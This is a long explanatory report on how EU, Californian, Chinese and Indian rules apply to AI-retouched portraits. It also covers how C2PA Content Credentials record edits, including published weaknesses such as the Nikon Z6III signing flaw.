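Under the Commission's guidelines, removing a person from a picture requires a mark if it changes the picture's meaning, but their discussion of deep fakes gives the removal of a passer-by as an example of an insignificant edit. The most likely reading is that removing a stranger from the background of a portrait doesn't change its meaning, though it would if the picture were evidence of who was on the street that day.

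### Large edits that fool nobody

Larger edits deceive people more, but only up to the point where people notice them, so size alone does not determine which edits are material enough to need disclosure. Several of these rules allow even the very largest edits. Meta can still offer teenagers effects that give them puppy faces, Norway exempts obvious jokes, and the EU does not count a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower as a deep fake.

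Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old campaigner on body image, told NPR that she finds it easy to dismiss a picture that is obviously AI-generated, but that slight edits draw her into comparing herself with the person shown. If she is typical, a disclosure threshold that exempts small edits would miss the harmful ones, and teenagers can still use the filters that should most worry their parents under the settlement.

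This is one teenager's account, though, and the experiment on teenagers that MacCallum and Widdows describe gives it little support. In that experiment, subtle retouching lowered self-esteem only when a notice disclosed it. One experiment can't prove Lerner wrong, but a label may not be the way to help her.

Her objection also concerns harm, but a disclosure rule may have a different purpose. Someone who sees a jaw that is 2% too narrow still knows nearly what the woman's face looks like. A rule meant to keep viewers accurately informed therefore need not cover that edit, though one meant to protect their self-esteem might have to.

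### Small edits that add up

Suppose the woman's jaw is 300 pixels wide in the portrait, and she uses an AI tool to narrow it by 2%. She likes the result and does it nine more times:

$$300 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 245$$

Her jaw is now 18% narrower, although no single step was large enough to matter. Whether the app has to mark the picture may depend on whether it compares the result with the original photo or only with the previous step. The Act refers to the "input data", which could mean the output of the previous step. The European Commission likewise writes of changes that AI makes "during its output generation process", which could mean one step at a time. That reading would make the duty very easy to avoid, so it would be better to compare the exported file with the one the user first opened.

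An app can compare the edited picture with the original while the picture is open. Facetune's before-and-after button already needs both versions. But if a user saves a portrait and reopens it the next day, or finishes it in another app, the software may treat the edited file as the original. Only a record that stays with the picture could correct the mistake.

Different small edits are harder to add up than ten identical ones. A woman might smooth her skin a little in a photo, enlarge her eyes slightly and trim her nose. Each change could pass as cosmetic, and her friends would still recognise her, but someone who had only seen the picture on a dating app might not. A smoother cheek and a shorter nose can't sensibly be combined into one number, so somebody has to compare the original and edited faces and judge. The deep-fake test allows for that because it applies to the picture as a whole.

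Edits made in many small steps cause little difficulty for news organisations or Norway. World Press Photo compares the finished picture with the camera file, so the number of steps makes no difference, and Norway requires the label from the first step. But a threshold that low also covers a great many edits that don't matter to anyone.

The Meta clause looks easier to get around because it describes what a filter does to a face. A teenager might apply a permitted filter, save the picture and apply the filter again. The states could judge the final result instead, but Meta would then need to know what the face looked like before the first filter.

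### The same jaw made by hand and by AI

Suppose a woman narrows her jaw in a portrait by dragging its outline with a finger, and a friend gets the same result by typing a request to an AI tool. Both edits would mislead viewers equally about her jaw. A picture editor would reject both portraits, and Norway would require the same label on each if they were advertisements. Under the AI Act, only the friend's version could need a mark or count as a deep fake, because the marking and deep-fake rules cover only content that AI has generated or manipulated.

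There are two reasonable arguments for a rule based on the tool. The first is scale. A person with an image model can produce ten thousand convincing faces in an afternoon, which nobody could do by hand, and the European Commission includes "manipulation at scale" among the risks that the duties are meant to reduce. The second is that the rule is easier to automate, because an app can record which of its tools the user ran but can't determine whether anyone will care about the result.

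The argument from scale is weak for an edit like reshaping a jaw, because Facetune's users have been able to do that with a finger since 2013, and typing a request is not much faster. The argument from convenience is better, but it assumes that software divides neatly into AI and everything else. Meding and Sorge warn that marketing claims don't reliably show whether a tool uses AI. They also mention BodyAI, a tool in the photo editor Luminar Neo with a slider that makes a torso slimmer or fuller. As with Facetune's body reshaping, the AI in such a tool may only locate the body.

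Under the guidelines, the marking duty covers existing content that an AI system alters on a person's instructions, but not the output of "simple data processing". If a model determines how a retouched jaw looks, the AI system has altered the picture. If the model only finds the edge of the jaw and the user decides how far to move it, the edit could defensibly be put in either category. A company that wanted to avoid the mark could move its product towards the second design and still give customers the same results.

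Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists measures that the largest online platforms may adopt against systemic risks, such as disinformation in elections. One is to put prominent markings on generated or manipulated images that falsely appear authentic. The European Commission says this covers pictures altered with AI "or by any other tool". But a narrowed jaw in a photo on one woman's account is unlikely to pose a systemic risk.

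## Who must disclose: the app, the user or the platform

Suppose a woman in France slims her waist with an AI tool in Facetune and posts the picture on Instagram for her friends. Under the European Commission's reading of the AI Act, Facetune's maker must put a machine-readable mark in the file, but she doesn't have to label the picture. Instagram doesn't have to look for the mark, display it or keep it. Her friends may therefore see no notice, even if everyone obeys the Act.

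### The app

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) apply the marking duty to any company that offers an AI system under its own name, whether or not it is based in the EU or charges for the product. Being Israeli does not exempt Lightricks. A company that builds its app on another company's image model may rely on the marks that model adds, but it remains responsible if they fall short.

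The app must mark the pictures even when the customer is a private person. In the Commission's example, someone who makes a personal Christmas card with deep fakes on it does not have to label them, but the app's duty remains.

The Act also requires the provider to give anyone likely to see the picture access to a tool that reports, in readable form, whether the provider's AI made or altered it. This is sensible, since only matching software can recognise a mark hidden in the pixels.

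The mark may contain very little. Under paragraph 73 of the guidelines, providers don't have to keep a full history of a picture's origin and edits. The file could record only that AI manipulated the portrait, without mentioning the waist or how far it moved. If the woman narrowed her jaw in ten small steps, the Act would not oblige the app to keep a record that shows the total change. The mark shouldn't identify her either, because the Commission tells companies not to process information about a picture's creator for this purpose.

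Viewers also have to look for the mark. In paragraph 77, the Commission reads "first exposure" narrowly, as the moment when someone opens a detection tool. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 143, where it describes first exposure, for both marks and labels, as any moment when a person is likely to encounter the content and perceive the disclosure. In paragraph 142, it rejects information that companies hide under layers of menus. One of the woman's friends would have to save the portrait, guess which app had edited it and upload it to that company's detector, which takes much more effort than opening a menu.

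A practical argument supports the narrow reading. Lightricks doesn't control Instagram's screen, so it could only reach every viewer by printing a visible notice on the picture itself. The Act makes deployers responsible for visible labelling, and it would make little sense to impose the same duty on app makers through a rule about timing. But under the narrow reading, the Act requires no one to visibly label a picture that has no deployer.

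### The user

Whether the woman must add a label depends first on whether her use is professional. The Commission counts an activity as professional if someone regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or if it is otherwise part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance work.

The exemption for personal use doesn't depend on audience size. One of the Commission's examples of exempt use is a person who makes deep fakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. A woman who earns nothing from her account could therefore show a million followers a photo with her waist slimmed and not label it, while a part-time influencer with 900 followers might need a label. Earnings are easier to establish than influence, but they are a poor guide to how many people a picture misleads.

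If the jeweller regularly pays the woman for posts, she is a deployer. She must then label the portrait if it counts as a deep fake, but it is uncertain whether slimming her waist makes it one. A single paid post is harder to classify because the benefit isn't regular, but the job may still be freelance work.

Facetune's other uses are awkward to divide into professional and personal. An estate agent who edits a property listing is clearly working and someone who edits a dating profile clearly isn't, though the people who see that profile have more reason to care about the edit than most of an influencer's followers do. A generated headshot for a job application is harder to classify, because the Commission treats occupational activity as professional but the applicant doesn't have the job yet.

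The jeweller may have no duty to disclose. According to the Commission, a company that hires an advertising agency without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. The same reasoning should protect a jeweller who pays for a post and leaves the editing to the woman. A jeweller who told her to slim her waist with AI would look much more like a deployer. Under the AI Act, an advertiser therefore has some reason not to ask how a picture was made, but Norway's retouching rule makes the advertiser liable as well as the influencer.

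There is another gap if the jeweller finds the woman's private portrait and, with her permission, uses it in an advertisement. Neither of them is a deployer. She edited the picture for herself, and the jeweller only passed on AI content made by someone else, which the Commission says doesn't make someone a deployer. The Commission encourages professionals in this position to inform viewers and notes that other laws may require them to. The ban on misleading advertising wouldn't help much, since the slimmer waist doesn't mislead anyone about the earrings. Brands often repost customers' pictures, so this could happen a lot.

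The Act covers deployers outside the EU, including influencers, if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content. The Commission says this includes posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet. The Act would therefore cover a deep fake that an influencer in Brazil posts on her public account, but a European authority would struggle to collect a fine from her.

### The platform

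Instagram is neither the provider nor the deployer when somebody edits a picture elsewhere. The Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act sets no penalty for a platform that does neither. If the woman instead slims her waist with an AI tool that Meta has built into Instagram, Meta is the provider and must mark the file, though it would not have to mark an identical portrait edited in Facetune.

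The Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The Commission expects machine-readable marks to help, because platforms can use them to find AI content and decide what to label. The Digital Services Act lists serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being among the risks, so a regulator could ask how millions of retouched portraits affect teenagers.

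If the regulator suggested labelling, Meta could reasonably reply that labels have failed to improve body image in most experiments and that it would rather restrict certain filters. The Digital Services Act therefore lets officials question a platform about retouching, but it doesn't give the woman's friends a right to see a notice.

### The code of practice

The AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a technique. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), independent experts in a process run by the EU's AI Office, supplied the details in June in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. They found that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for pictures, so companies that sign the Code commit to using two.

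The first technique is signed metadata, which records in the file that AI generated or manipulated the content, with a time stamp and a digital signature that exposes tampering. The Code doesn't name a standard. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, believes that only C2PA, the open standard behind Content Credentials, meets the description. The second is an invisible watermark in the pixels, which serves as a backup because metadata is easily separated from a picture. Signatories must test whether the marks and their detectors together survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. They can later switch to one technique if they prove it works at least as well as the two combined.

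Signatories must also try to keep existing metadata in pictures their AI transforms. They must forbid users from deliberately removing it, and they may not sell or promote tools that remove marks. If the woman slims her waist in one signatory's app and changes her hair with another's AI, the first mark should survive. But the Code doesn't cover software without AI, so if she then crops the picture in an old editor that discards metadata, only the watermark will be left.

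The parts of the Code most useful for retouching are optional for signatories. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to record the type of operation, such as the removal of an object, and recommend combining several edits into one entry. Someone reading a dating profile would learn far more from "body reshaped" than from "manipulated with AI". They also encourage companies to provide a button for adding a visible label, which would suit users who are willing to disclose the edit.

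The rules on detection are stricter. Signatories must offer their detector for free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users if the detector is expensive to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators never pay. The detector must show, where feasible, whether its result is based on metadata or a watermark, and it may show which part of the picture changed. The company must delete an uploaded picture immediately after the check, which matters for portraits because the person using the detector will usually be uploading somebody else's face.

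At present a viewer who suspects a watermark may have to try one company's detector after another. Signed metadata already has a common standard, but watermarks don't, so the Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can do this in several ways:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the right detector;
- a public "signpost" in the picture that indicates which detector to use;
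- a shared detector that any signatory may join;
- another solution that works comparably well.

The law firm Freshfields calls this the most notable tightening in the final text. The change would help the woman's friends more than any other part of the Code, because they cannot know which app she used. One of them would still have to be suspicious enough to check.

### Which app makers have signed

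The Code is voluntary. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which offer tools that can edit photographs, and Black Forest Labs and Bria.ai, which supply image models to other companies.

The list does not include Lightricks, Adobe, Canva, Meitu, Picsart, Snap, the phone makers Apple and Samsung, or TikTok's original parent company, ByteDance. Several of the largest AI companies have signed the Code, but few of the firms best known for retouching selfies have. More companies signed the section on visible labels, including several offices of the advertising agency McCann and the jeweller Bulgari.

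A company that hasn't signed the Code may still be complying with the law. Adobe's software already adds metadata to pictures when someone uses a qualifying generative tool. Pictures from an app that uses a signatory's model may also carry that model's watermark. But a company that stays outside the Code has to prove that its own method is adequate, and the European Commission warns that different national authorities will assess this individually. Under the guidelines, such companies should compare their measures with the Code's and expect more requests for information. Authorities may also reduce a fine for a company that has followed the Code. Lightricks would gain something by signing, but if its marks already work, it may see little reason to take on the Code's testing and paperwork.

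### Dates, authorities and fines

The extension to 2 December for existing systems is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a package of amendments published on 24 July, only nine days before the transparency duties began. The extension covers only marking and detection, and AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, stresses that it doesn't postpone the other transparency duties. An influencer who posted a deep fake in September therefore had to label it, even if the app that made it didn't yet have to mark the file.

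Nobody has to mark pictures made before August, and existing apps could lawfully produce unmarked ones during the four-month grace period. So for years to come, the absence of a mark will be weak evidence that a portrait is untouched, even if every company now complies.

On the same day, the EU began to ban some edits outright. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that AI systems may no longer produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Under the amending regulation, a general editing app breaches the ban if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if its maker never intended this use. The ban doesn't cover changes to the background or brightness of an existing intimate picture. The EU has concluded that disclosure is no remedy for the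 banned images because a label would not help the person shown.

National authorities in each EU country enforce the marking and labelling duties, but the AI Office in Brussels takes over when a company builds its system on its own general-purpose model, one suited to a wide range of tasks. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the July amendments extended the Office's authority, with some exceptions, to AI systems embedded in very large platforms. The AI Office would probably supervise a waist-slimming tool inside Instagram, while a national authority might supervise Facetune, depending on whose model it uses.

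Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to these authorities. A friend of the woman, for example, could report an app that failed to mark the portrait. A complaint about the woman herself would fail because the rules place no duty on her.

For large companies, the ceiling on fines is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized ones it is the lower of the two, which makes a large difference to small app makers. A firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most

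$$0.03 \times €10\text{ million} = €300{,}000$$

and the authority would still have to consider how serious the breach was and whether the company cooperated. The fines for the new ban on intimate images go up to €35 million or 7%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), points out that some earlier coverage had wrongly applied the 7% figure to missing marks.

It is too early to judge enforcement. No authority could have fined an existing app for missing marks before 2 December. Newer apps have been liable since August, but many authorities were not ready. Poland's AI office opened on 28 October, and 凤凰网科技 describes it as the first national enforcer in the EU to be fully set up. It can inspect companies, order them to correct a breach or stop using a system, and impose fines. The same report says common technical standards for marking are still being prepared,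 so the first disputes may well be about whether a mark was good enough.

### California, China and India

Other governments have divided the work differently. The table follows the same slimmed waist through four sets of rules.

| Rules | Does a slimmed waist count? | Size threshold for the app | Duty on a private user | Duty on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes on the Commission's wording, if AI made the change | None | None | None for pictures it only hosts |
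| California | Uncertain for the hidden mark | Over 1 million monthly users | None | From 2027, show and keep provenance data |
| China | Probably for the hidden mark, uncertain for the visible label | None | Declare AI content when posting it | Check for marks and label the post |
| India | Uncertain, whichever tool made the change | None | Declare synthetic content on large platforms | On large platforms, check the declaration and label the post |

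California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers companies that produce a generative AI system with more than a million monthly users and make it available in California. Facetune probably passes that threshold, since Lightricks claims over 15 million users for it and two sister apps. Covered companies must provide a free detection tool, put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, and give users the option of adding a visible one.

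The law's wording leaves unclear whether a retouched photograph needs the hidden disclosure, so a court would have to decide. The optional visible disclosure is for pictures that the company's AI "created or altered", while the compulsory hidden disclosure is for AI-generated content that the system "created". An app maker could argue that a real photograph in which the app has slimmed someone's waist is altered, not created, and so needs no hidden disclosure. But the hidden disclosure has to name the system that "created or altered" the picture, which suggests that lawmakers had alterations in mind too.

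AB 853 gives platforms disclosure duties that EU law does not. From 1 January 2027, social networks and other platforms with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows a recognised standard. They must tell users when the data reliably indicates that generative AI made or substantially altered a picture, and let users inspect it. They must not knowingly remove it. If Facetune adds such data to the portrait, Instagram would have to show it to a friend in Los Angeles but not to one in Lyon. Duties for camera and phone makers begin in 2028. A company that breaks the rules on hidden disclosure faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a month of non-compliance could cost $150,000 even at one violation a day.

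China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, involve the app, the user and the platform. AI service providers of any size must put a hidden mark in the metadata of generated or synthesised content. They must also add a visible label to certain kinds of content that might confuse the public, including face swaps and edits that significantly change a person's identifying features. A heavily reshaped face could count as such an edit. A slimmed waist is less likely to, because it hardly affects whether people can recognise the person. The accompanying national standard requires the label's lettering to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels on a portrait 1080 pixels wide.

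Chinese platforms must check the metadata of uploads for a mark of AI generation. If a platform finds one, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds none, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated when the user declares AI content, and as suspected AI-generated when its own software detects signs of AI. Using three labels is more honest than using one, because viewers can see how strong the evidence is.

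China's rules come closest to requiring users themselves to disclose. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, and the rules have no exemption for private life like the one in the EU's AI Act. A user may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's duty to label and then keep a record of the request for at least six months. A record of who asked for an unlabelled copy is the kind of personal information that the European Commission wants to keep out of the disclosure process.

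**India.** Since 20 February 2026, India's rules for online intermediaries have covered pictures that someone has "artificially or algorithmically" created, modified or altered with a computer so that they appear real. The definition doesn't require AI, so a jaw that the woman narrows with her finger can count just as much as one that a model redraws. The rules exempt routine or good-faith editing and enhancement that doesn't materially alter or misrepresent the substance of the picture. A beauty edit might qualify as good-faith enhancement, but perhaps not if it is drastic enough to misrepresent the woman's body.

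In India, online services that offer tools for making synthetic content must label it and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. An app that does all its work on the phone could argue that this rule doesn't cover it because it isn't an intermediary. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether the pictures they upload are synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label those that are. A platform that knowingly lets violations pass risks losing its protection from liability for what users post, which could cost it more than a fixed fine. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to label too much, and could label a portrait as synthetic when the user had only smoothed her skin.

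Penalties for retouching are hard to find under any of these rules. China's internet regulator has acted against apps and accounts over missing AI labels, but it is unclear whether any of those cases involved a retouched selfie. A regulator with limited staff is likely to start with fraud and fake news, where a victim complains and the falsehood is easy to prove. Few people would complain about the edit to the woman's waist, and those who noticed it would mostly be her friends.

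## How provenance metadata records an edit

Suppose the woman's friend takes the portrait with a phone that signs its photographs, and the woman edits it in apps that sign their edits. The file then contains Content Credentials, a chain of signed records in which each device or app lists what it did. Her friends can use software that checks these records to see who signed each step and whether anyone has changed the file since the last signature. They can't see how far she moved the outline of her waist unless an app recorded that, and the standard doesn't require apps to do so.

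### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character code beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 code, so a matching code is very good evidence that the file is the same.

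If a phone stores a hash of a woman's portrait and she then slims her waist in the picture, a checker that computes the hash again will get a different code. The code would also differ if she had altered one pixel or saved the picture again at a lower quality. A mismatch therefore shows that the file changed, but not how much.

A hash also can't stop someone from changing the picture and storing a new hash beside it. To make that detectable, the phone needs a digital signature, which relies on two linked numbers called keys. The phone computes the signature from the record using the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can test the signature, and the test fails if the record has changed. Nobody can make a new signature that passes without the private key.

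The checker still needs a way to identify whose public key it is using. A certificate signed by a certificate authority links the key to a named company or product. C2PA keeps a list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates. Secure websites use the same type of certificate. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established technologies like this one so that existing systems could easily adopt Content Credentials.

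### What one record contains

C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, calls each record a manifest. (Version 2.4 followed in April.) A manifest consists of statements about the picture, called assertions, a claim that lists them, and a signature. One of the statements contains the hash of the picture. The claim contains a hash of every statement, and the signature covers the claim:

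$$\text{picture} \xrightarrow{\text{hash}} \text{statement} \xrightarrow{\text{hash}} \text{claim} \xrightarrow{\text{private key}} \text{signature}$$

Altering a pixel breaks the first link, and altering a statement breaks the second. The record is usually stored inside the picture file, so the first hash has to skip the part that holds it. The standard allows the hash to skip other parts too. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves out the location data. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) put a false location into one of the phone's photos, and the checker did not detect the change.

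Some statements in a provenance record come from a source other than the app that signs it. If a user types a caption, the app can record it as gathered from elsewhere, and the signature then shows only that the caption was there when the app signed.

The list of actions is the most important statement for retouching. Version 2.2 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* defines about two dozen standard action names, none of which means reshaping a body. An app that edited the portrait would have to choose from these names.

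| Edit | Standard action that fits | What the name covers |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten the picture | Adjusted colour | Changes to tone, saturation and so on |
| Remove the pimple | Drawing, or edited | Use of a brush or eraser, or any editorial change |
| Smooth the skin | Filtered, or enhanced | A filter or style, or a non-editorial improvement such as noise reduction |
| Narrow the jaw | Edited | Any editorial change |
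| Slim the waist | Edited | Any editorial change |
| Remove the passer-by | Deleted, or edited | Removal of an area of the picture, or any editorial change |

C2PA defines an editorial change as one that alters the meaning or intent of the content. Recording skin smoothing as "enhanced", a label for non-editorial changes, therefore implies that the smoothing didn't change the picture's meaning, which regulators find hard to judge. C2PA promises a clearer editing history in version 2.3, but its examples are resizing, markup and redactions.

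The app maker can also record much more specific details, all of which are optional. It can invent its own action names, as in one of C2PA's examples, where an imaginary photo editor has an action called "beauty-filter". It can add a description in ordinary words, mark the region that changed, and store the settings it used. A record could therefore show where the app moved the outline of the waist inward, and that it moved it by ten pixels. It could also show that the woman used the same tool ten times, which would help with small edits that add up.

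An app can also declare that its list of changes is complete. If it doesn't, a checker may assume that the app made changes it didn't list. Version 2.3 recommends that apps state whether the list is complete.

### The portrait in two signing apps

Suppose the phone signs the portrait, the woman makes the first five edits in one signing app, and she removes the passer-by with generative AI in another. The finished file contains three records, which might read as follows in plain words, with A, B and C standing for hashes.

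| Signed by | Statements in the record |
|---|---|
| The phone | Created this picture with a digital camera on 3 May. The picture's hash is A. |
| The first app | Opened the picture that came with the phone's record. Adjusted the colour, used a brush, applied a filter and made two edits. No other changes. The picture's hash is B. |
| The second app | Opened the picture that came with the first app's record. Deleted an area and filled it using generative AI. No other changes. The picture's hash is C. |

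When one of her friends opens the file in a checker, the software works backwards from the newest record:

1. It finds the second app's record and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.
2. It tests the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate.
3. It computes the hash of each statement and compares it with the claim.
4. It computes the hash of the picture and compares it with C.
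5. It follows the links to the two earlier records and tests their signatures in the same way.

The checker can't compare the picture with A or B, because the file no longer contains the pixels that produced those hashes. It can establish that the phone once signed a picture with hash A, and that the first app reported starting from that picture. It can't calculate whether the narrower jaw came from the original one, so that connection depends on the first app having honestly reported what it opened. The friend who took the portrait could check more if she kept the original file, since its hash should be A.

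The finished file might also include a thumbnail of the portrait from before the woman slimmed her waist, because C2PA recommends that an app store a small preview of the picture it opened. A pimple would probably be too small to see in the thumbnail, but the change to her waist might be visible. That would be very useful to a picture editor, but on a private portrait it could reveal her original waist, which she would rather not share. The preview is only recommended, so an app can leave it out. An app can also remove some statements from earlier records, as long as the new record lists what it removed.

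Certificates expire, so the software should also get a time-stamp from an outside service to show that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. Without a time-stamp, the record stops being valid when the certificate expires. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. They also replaced the time-stamp on a picture, and the checkers did not detect the change.

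### The same portrait with a non-signing app in the middle

Now suppose the first app doesn't sign. The woman uses it to brighten the portrait and retouch her skin, jaw and waist, then removes the passer-by in the second app as before. The conclusions a checker can draw depend on what the first app did with the phone's record.

If the first app kept the phone's record in the file, the picture no longer matches hash A in that record. The second app should notice this when it opens the file. Under C2PA, it should then warn the woman and, if she carries on, store the failed result in its own record. A viewer could then conclude that the phone signed a picture, something changed the file afterwards, and the second app removed part of the picture with AI. The viewer couldn't tell whether the unexplained change was an edit to her waist or a slight reduction in file size. If nobody used a second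 app, the viewer would see only the mismatch. Google Photos shows an error when someone has modified a file without properly updating its record.

If the first app discarded the phone's record, the second app opens an ordinary file with no history. Its new record lists "opened an existing picture" and then the edit to the passer-by. Every statement in the record is true, and the signature is valid. The second app can even mark the list of actions as complete, because that covers only its own actions. A viewer who reads "no other changes" could easily conclude that nobody altered the woman's waist.

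Someone can therefore hide a retouch without forging anything, by making it in an app that doesn't sign provenance metadata and then cropping the photograph in one that does. Most people who end up with a record that omits a retouch won't have planned it and will just have used two apps.

A file with no record shows even less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a record as evidence of provenance but draws no conclusion from its absence. This is the right approach, but viewers may not follow it, because people in experiments readily treated a missing AI label as a sign of truth.

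### Captured, edited with AI or generated

The record's digital source type field is meant to distinguish pictures by how they were made. Its values, which come mainly from a list kept by IPTC, include separate terms for pictures captured by a digital camera, edited with generative AI, edited by a person using other means, and generated by an AI model.

C2PA requires a device or app that creates a picture, such as a phone, to fill in the field that indicates whether AI was involved. The field is optional when an app opens an existing picture, and the app can attach it to individual actions. If another company's app recorded an edit without indicating whether AI was involved, Google Photos displays "May have been edited by AI tools."

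The field records the editing method, so it is a poor guide to how much a face has changed, as is a label that covers only AI. If the woman drags the outline of her jaw with a finger, the correct value is the one for human edits, however far she moves it. If she uses generative AI, the value is the same whether the AI removed litter from the pavement or redrew her whole face.

Summaries make the problem worse by omitting details that the record contains. Google Photos shows "Edited with AI tools" for a generative edit that creates new pixels, and "Edited with non-AI tools" for ordinary changes such as cropping and rotating. If a woman slimmed her waist with ordinary warping, her friends would presumably see the second label, just as they would for a crop. If she used a generative tool to remove a passer-by, they would see the more alarming first label, although that change matters less to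 them.

The field is much more useful for a wholly generated picture. If a model made a headshot from the woman's selfies, the field should contain the value for AI generation, and a viewer who reads it learns that no camera took the picture.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a set of statements, and that the statements and the protected parts of the file have not changed since. It does not show that the statements are true or complete. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) makes this point about the C2PA standard, and C2PA says its specifications should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad. The signer is usually a device or app, so the signature on the portrait doesn't prove that the woman made the edits.

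Provenance metadata can carry a genuine signature and still be false, as Nikon discovered in 2025. On 27 August it released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a flaw in the camera's multiple exposure mode. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* explains that this mode blends several images into a single file. Horshack used it to make the camera sign a picture from another camera that had no certificate.

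He then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's raw format, and inserted it into a file from a second Z6III. The signing camera used this file in a multiple exposure and signed the result, although it hadn't taken the picture of the pug. He did this without stealing a key or breaking the cryptography.

PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) quotes Nikon's account from an email to its customers. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service, and announced that it would invalidate every certificate it had put on cameras since the launch. Customers could no longer use the credentials on pictures signed with those certificates as proof of provenance, even if they had done nothing wrong, because a checker can't tell their pictures from Horshack's by the signature. An editing app that signed millions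 of portraits with one certificate would face a much harder decision about whether to invalidate it.

Withdrawing the certificates also didn't work straight away. Cameras that stayed offline could keep signing pictures. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that such a camera will still display a withdrawn certificate as valid. The checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates by default. When someone switched that check on, Horshack's pictures correctly failed.

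Golaszewski and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Adobe's checker still showed a picture as validly signed, although Nikon had withdrawn the certificate used to sign it, by their account in November 2025. Another checker showed the picture as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been withdrawn. C2PA makes checking for withdrawal optional for privacy reasons, and software that does check has to query an online service about the certificate. The researchers would prefer to make the check compulsory and let software download a list of withdrawn certificates, which reveals less about what a person is looking at.

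They conclude that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism or legal evidence. Their objections matter less for a street portrait, because someone who wants to hide that she slimmed a waist has no reason to forge a raw file when she can use an app that doesn't sign its edits.

### Which cameras and apps sign

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to sign its photographs. Google's Pixel 10, an ordinary phone, also signs them, and Google Photos labels photographs taken with the default settings "Media captured with a camera". The record begins when the phone saves the file, after any processing inside the camera.

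Google Photos also signs edits on Android and iPhones, though its web version doesn't support Content Credentials. If a picture already has a valid record, the app adds both AI and non-AI edits to it. If the picture has none, the app starts a record only when the user saves an AI edit. A person with an older phone can therefore crop and brighten a portrait without creating a record, and if they later save an AI edit, the record will begin with that edit. Google warns that the app doesn't always sign or maintain records when it is offline.

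Adobe introduced automatic records for generative edits across its main product lines during August 2026. According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, a record may contain the name and version of the AI system, the model, the time, whether the system generated or edited the content, and an identifier for each use. The list doesn't include the kind of edit or its size. When a user combines several pictures, Adobe keeps any history each one had. Adobe has not added records to older content, though some apps, such as its image generator Firefly, were already adding them before the change.

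Google and Adobe both create a new record when an edit uses generative AI. This fits the legal duties to mark AI content, but it means the oldest and most common kinds of retouching are the least likely to be recorded.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says that C2PA's certification programme verifies that signing tools, checkers and certificate authorities follow the specification. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on what companies report about their own products and doesn't examine the source code. Apps also can't always read each other's records. Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the standard, and it can't read records that another app has stored online instead of in the file.

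Few published pictures have a provenance record. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports the results of a regular survey that checks images for these records. On 1 July 2026, the survey found them in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. That was before Adobe's change. Some of the other images may also have lost their records before publication, so the figure measures how many pictures still have a record when they reach viewers, not how many tools add one.

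### Finding a lost record

The hash works only while the file stays unchanged. A screenshot of the portrait has a different hash and no record, even if it looks identical, and platforms often alter or remove the record when someone uploads a picture. C2PA therefore allows a second kind of link, called a soft binding. The signer keeps a copy of the record in an online repository, and a checker uses the picture's appearance to find it.

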